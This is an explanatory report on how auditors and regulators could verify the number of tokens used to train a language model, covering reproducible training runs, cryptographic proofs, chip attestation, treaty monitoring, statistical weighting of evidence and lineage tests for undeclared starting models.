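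Gensyn made the complete pretraining run of its Open-1B model exactly reproducible. It trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. It released all the training data, the seed that generates the starting weights, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that the result is identical.

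The published batch sizes let an outsider verify the token count with simple arithmetic:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 billion | 3.15 million | 1,272 |
| Main | 356 billion | 4.72 million | 75,446 |
| Last | 40 billion | 9.44 million | 4,239 |
| Total | 400 billion | – | 80,957 |

The total matches the number of steps Gensyn reports. If auditors replay every step from the starting weights to the final ones, the developer cannot hide training on extra tokens between those two points. Replaying only some steps gives weaker assurance, because a false record of one step could conceal a long stretch of other training. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to divide the steps among themselves.

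Exact reproduction made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, and after 400 billion tokens the loss was about 0.2 nats higher than in a comparison run at 16 bits. A fivefold slowdown would increase the training time for Llama 3.1 405B from 31 million chip-hours to about 154 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add almost $250 million, which few commercial developers would accept paying for an audit.

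### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The developer first commits to the data and weights by publishing a short code that prevents it from changing them later without detection. It then proves that each training step followed from the one before. An unbroken chain of proofs from the starting weights to the released ones would rule out both added and missing data.

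The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes on one chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, the proofs would take about 1.5 billion chip-hours and cost almost $3 billion. Proving pretraining would probably be harder still, because it changes every weight.

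This is still a large improvement. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove training on one batch of 16 inputs, even though the network was much simpler.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving a result of it instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't directly show how many tokens the developer used. It could let an auditor apply the loss test to a closed model, but with the same uncertainty as for an open one.

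### Attestation by chips

An approach that takes fewer resources is to train the model on chips that can produce evidence of the software they run. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that such hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. An auditor can trace the signature to the manufacturer and confirm which program is running.

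That signature alone doesn't give a token count, so the program would also have to count the tokens and sign the total. Even then, the developer could have trained the model elsewhere before or afterward. The signed log therefore has to begin with known starting weights, end with the released weights and cover every step in between.

NVIDIA's chips have supported this kind of protection since the H100. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that this makes it possible to run heavy computations such as training inside a protected environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Large training runs could slow down more, because thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

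On older hardware, often only the main processor has a protected environment, and training a large model entirely inside it is usually impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes leaving the heavy computation to an unprotected AI chip while the protected processor recalculates random samples of it. All of these methods also depend on the chips' security. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip.

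### Regulators and treaties

California's AB 2013 and the European Union's public summaries rely on figures that developers supply. Proposed international treaties would go further because rival countries would not trust each other's figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training above 10²² operations and give inspectors restricted access to the training data. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold after training on about 208 billion tokens.

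The proposals differ greatly on what to prohibit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set limits. The lowest ban on training starts at 10²⁴ operations and the highest at 10²⁷. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these thresholds correspond to training on 2.4 trillion and 2,400 trillion tokens.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on which the Proof-of-Training-Data work builds, proposes that chips keep occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. The developer would have to provide a valid transcript for every snapshot an auditor examines. Unreported training could leave a snapshot that no declared transcript explains, so the auditor could detect the training without knowing the hidden data.

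Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest estimating a data center's total computation from power use and other measurements, then checking whether the declared work accounts for all of it. This applies the hardware ceiling on tokens to a whole site and uses measurements the developer doesn't control. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that the results of undeclared work are hard to export.

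None of this is ready for routine use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip compute meters and cryptographic proof of training among the tools that treaty proposals depend on but aren't yet good enough for governance. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical checks until research advances, and note that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner. Auditors could repeat parts of declared training runs in a data center that all sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such a facility "a tall order".

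Even so, interest in verification is growing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by Shih, Song and colleagues on November 24, 2026, examines how the two countries could cooperate on verification. A week later, Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) described a trend toward first verifying that chips only run permitted models and don't train new ones. Lui writes that checking limits on training is arguably more demanding but would allow some training to continue. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong user David (in Somerville) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

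## Combining the tests in one audit

Suppose a developer releases the weights of an 8-billion-parameter base model and reports training it on 6 trillion tokens, when the true number was 18 trillion. The developer states that training began from random weights and that the reported count uses the model's own tokenizer and includes every training stage and all repeated data. An outside auditor has the weights and the technical report.

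The auditor should begin with cheap checks that could settle the question and leave the expensive, inconclusive ones for last.

| Order | Check | Rough cost | Result that would end the audit early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the documents and ask what the count covers | Hours of reading | Uncounted stages or repeats explain the other 12 trillion tokens |
| 2 | Compare the weights with possible starting models | Minutes per model | A match, which turns the question to inherited tokens |
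| 3 | Measure the unused embedding rows | Minutes | More shrinkage than 6 trillion tokens could cause |
| 4 | Check chip-hours against a supplier's records | Depends on access | Too few hours for 18 trillion tokens |
| 5 | Measure loss on fresh text | A few chip-hours per model | None |
| 6 | Compare benchmark scores after equal fine-tuning | About $20,000 for 56 models | None |

The list omits the quantization test because Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization error follows the learning rate much more closely than it follows the token count.

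In this case, the documents mention no other stages, the weights match no released model, and the unused rows provide no evidence because the developer has set them to zero, as in MiniCPM5-2B. Had the rows been left intact, they could have been decisive. Suppose the developer truthfully reports a weight decay of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 million tokens per step, and the learning rate averaged half its peak. Training on the reported 6 trillion tokens would shrink an unused row about 77,000-fold, while training on 18 trillion would shrink it about 5 × 10¹⁴-fold. Even at the peak rate throughout, the larger shrinkage would take 1.1 million steps, or 9 trillion tokens, so the reported token count and settings could not all be correct.

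The chip-hours don't help either. The real run took about 607,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, and the developer reports that total honestly. For a run on 6 trillion tokens, that total implies 13% utilization, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 8B. A complete set of invoices for only 200,000 hours would have ended the audit, because at 50% utilization the chips could have processed at most 7.4 trillion tokens in BF16 or 14.8 trillion in FP8 in that time.

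### How far loss and benchmark scores shift the odds

The auditor now has only loss and benchmark scores, and needs a way to weigh them. Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare material from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) explains that they commonly report a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here, the hypotheses are that the developer trained on 18 trillion tokens and that it trained on 6 trillion. The ratio updates the odds:

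odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If results scatter normally, with the same spread under both hypotheses, then

likelihood ratio = exp((x × δ − δ²/2) ÷ σ²)

where x is the measured excess over what 6 trillion tokens predict, δ is the excess that 18 trillion would produce on average, and σ is the scatter among models with accurate counts.

For benchmark scores, the regression by Mertens and colleagues gives δ = 0.789 × log₁₀ 3 = 0.38 in log-odds and a scatter of about 0.50. If the model's excess is exactly 0.38, the ratio is

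exp(0.38² ÷ (2 × 0.50²)) = 1.3.

An auditor who had thought the two counts equally likely would now put the chance of 18 trillion at 57%. Even an excess of 1.0, enough to raise a model from an expected 50% to 73%, gives a ratio of only 3.4.

Loss is also weak evidence. With Epoch AI's constants, tripling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.015 nats, but the losses of published models vary by about 0.07 nats around a simple curve based on model size. A drop of exactly the expected size therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. If carefully matched reference models reduced the error to 0.7% of the loss, the best figure from controlled experiments, the ratio would be 1.7. With DeepMind's original constants, which predict a drop of 0.025 nats, it would be almost 5, so the ratio depends more on the choice of constants than on the measurement.

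Some tests give much stronger evidence than others. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a way to mark text so that its owner can later detect whether a model was trained on it. When marked text made up 10% of the training data, the test detected it in 73.4% of 7-billion-parameter models and falsely flagged 1% of clean ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 73, well above the 10 that forensic statisticians often call strong evidence. By comparison, flagging the top 5% of benchmark residuals would catch a threefold understatement about 19% of the time, for a ratio of 3.7.

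### Why the two ratios can't be multiplied

Multiplying the best-case ratio for loss by the one for benchmarks gives 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2. That would be correct only if the two errors were independent among models trained on the same number of tokens. They aren't, because unusually good data or a better architecture can lower a model's loss and raise its scores at the same time. The correct product is

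ratio for both = ratio for loss × ratio for benchmarks given the loss

If the two errors have a correlation of 0.7, for example, the combined ratio for results of the expected size is still 1.7, so the benchmarks add almost nothing. Adding more benchmarks helps little for the same reason. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, argues more generally that positive results with a shared cause are equivalent to a smaller "effective" number of independent ones.

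Some results can be combined by multiplication. Zhu and colleagues merge p-values from different layers with Fisher's method, which requires independent tests. They prove that these p-values are independent when the two models are unrelated and training treats all hidden units alike. No such proof exists for loss and benchmark scores, so an auditor can either estimate their correlation from models with known counts or report only the stronger result.

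### Low base rates and searches through many models

The conclusion also depends on how common understated counts are, which nobody knows because no public case is confirmed. If one developer in 50 reports a third of the true count, the odds before testing are 1 to 49, and a likelihood ratio of 1.7 raises the probability from 2% to only 3.4%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need a ratio of about 930.

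Screening many models makes false accusations almost certain. If an auditor screens 200 models, four of which have understated training-data counts, and flags benchmark results at the 5% level, the screen would flag about ten models with accurate counts and, on average, fewer than one of the four with understated counts. Even a test as strong as the one for marked text would flag about two models with accurate counts for every three with understated counts.

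The auditor might instead publish only the most striking result. Among 200 models with accurate counts, the highest residual would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the trend, as if the developer had used roughly 50 times the reported compute. Seen alone, that model would appear to have undisclosed training data. *Phantom Evidence* therefore asks researchers to report how many candidates they searched along with the strength of the evidence. The auditor can also use the search only to choose suspects, and then test them on new text and benchmarks. This removes the effect of luck in the first measurements, though a model trained on unusually good data would stand out again even if its count were accurate.

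### Calibrating on models with known counts

All these ratios depend on assumed scatter. Running the whole procedure on models with public token counts, while hiding those counts from the auditor, would replace the assumptions with measurements. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues list several suitable model families.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | Gradual fall |
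| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 4 to 6 trillion | Gradual fall, then a steep one |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | Constant, then a fall |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion | Constant, then a fall |

All four also have intermediate checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports 154 for each Pythia model, including ten from the first 512 steps, and says SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart. *OPEN-1B* would be a useful addition because anyone can verify its count by replaying the training steps.

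A blind trial could work as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the tests, the constants and the threshold for calling a count too low.
2. A colleague chooses the models, runs the measurements and passes on only the numbers, since an auditor who saw the weights could recognize the model. With each set comes a "reported" count, which is sometimes accurate and sometimes a third of the truth.
3. The auditor estimates D for each model, with a 95% range, using reference models from other families only.
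4. The colleague reveals the true counts, and they calculate each error as log₁₀(estimated D ÷ true D).

They should then publish the average error, its spread, how often the 95% range contained the true count, and how many accurate counts the auditor wrongly called too low. In the invented case, an estimate of 18 trillion would exclude 6 trillion at the 95% level only if the errors had a standard deviation below 0.24 in log10 units, which is a factor of about 1.75.

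An intermediate checkpoint saved while the learning rate is still high has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, so the auditor will underestimate D. The colleague can correct this by briefly training a copy of each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate. Checkpoints from one run also share data and settings, so testing 154 of them gives little evidence of how well the method would work on another developer's model. Even if the auditor made no false accusations across five independent model families, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

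As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run such a trial for total token counts. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues estimate how often a model saw particular byte tokens, and they describe their method as an order-of-magnitude tool that needs separate calibration for each model. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the size of a training set from weights alone, but for image generators fine-tuned through small add-ons. The researchers also released a test collection of more than 2,000 separately fine-tuned models. A similar collection for pretraining would require many full runs with known token counts, and only a few such runs are public.

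Comparisons across models with known token counts can at least eliminate bad tests. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) fitted a curve to the sizes of the weights in 12 models. The curve's shape parameter is about 1.20 for random starting weights. After training, its typical value for the feed-forward layers was still between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, although the reported token counts ranged from 300 billion to about 36 trillion. An auditor therefore can't use this parameter to estimate training length.

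### The same total with an undeclared starting model

Now suppose the developer did process only 6 trillion tokens, but started from another company's released model, which had already seen 12 trillion. The total is again 18 trillion, so the expected loss and benchmark signals are about the same size and just as inconclusive. Invoices for 200,000 H100-hours, which would have cleared the developer in the first case, would now be accurate but wouldn't show the earlier training. This is why the comparison with other models' weights comes before the hardware check.

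The auditor can begin with *modelDNA*, which reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with 37 reference models in about two minutes. In testing, it correctly identified the parents of all 13 models with documented parents and gave no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs. True parents scored at least 0.94, and unrelated models scored at most 0.66. The tool reports a match only at 0.90 or above and treats scores from 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive.

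A slower comparison, which takes 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card, can check the match. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first undoes any reordering or sign changes in the model's internal channels by matching the embedding tables, then compares attention weights with a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Llama 2 models scored at least 96.6% against their listed derivatives and at most 0.81% against independent models. The method separated all 60 related pairs from all 90 unrelated ones, and it still worked after up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, close to the 6 trillion here.

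These records are impressive but cover few cases. With no errors in 107 pairs, the false-positive rate could still be about 2.8%, even if the pairs were independent. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of about 36, and an auditor who started at a probability of 2% would be only 42% sure. The independence test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because its false-positive rate is proved mathematically rather than estimated from past results. For related models, its p-values can be too small for a computer to represent, so the main remaining risk is human error, such as downloading the wrong file. If that happened in one audit out of 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be at most 10,000, which is enough to raise the starting probability from 2% to 99.5%.

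Release dates and published checkpoints can help the auditor establish that the other model came first and that the developer started from its final version. An auditor who adds the 12 trillion inherited tokens to the 6 trillion is relying on the other company's reported count.

### Wording the findings

A false accusation can damage a developer's reputation and leave it with legal fees. *LiteGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting copied models, recommends treating a match as a reason for further tests or a formal third-party review. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), which audits published rankings, is similarly careful. Its harshest verdicts concern whether selecting the best of several models could have produced a published margin, and it never labels a claim "refuted" or says that a company did hidden testing.

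The same restraint suits token counts, because a measurement can contradict a number without showing why the developer published it.

| Result | What the auditor can say publicly |
|---|---|
| Documents reveal uncounted stages | "The reported 6 trillion tokens exclude these stages. Including them, the total is at least this much." |
| Loss and scores are better than expected | "The model does better than similar models with the same reported count. Better data could also explain this." |
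| Unused rows shrank too much | "The weights are inconsistent with the reported count and training settings taken together." |
| Verified chip-hours are too few | "These chips could not have processed 18 trillion tokens." |
| An exact lineage test is positive | "The weights are not independent of this earlier model's." |
| Lineage test positive, and records show the earlier model's final weights came first | "The count leaves out the tokens used to train the starting model, reported as 12 trillion." |
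| No test finds anything | "We found no evidence of extra tokens, but these tests could miss a threefold excess." |

The audit should report each claim alongside the scores of unrelated models. According to *modelDNA*, people argued for days over the correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen until someone compared it with the usual range for unrelated pairs.

The auditor should also show the finding to the developer before publishing it. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, and both the accusation and the denial were public within five days. Upstage took only a day to produce the logs and checkpoints that answered Ko. In the invented case, the auditor could ask for the same records, as well as the number of steps and the batch size, then multiply those two numbers to calculate how much data the training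 run processed.
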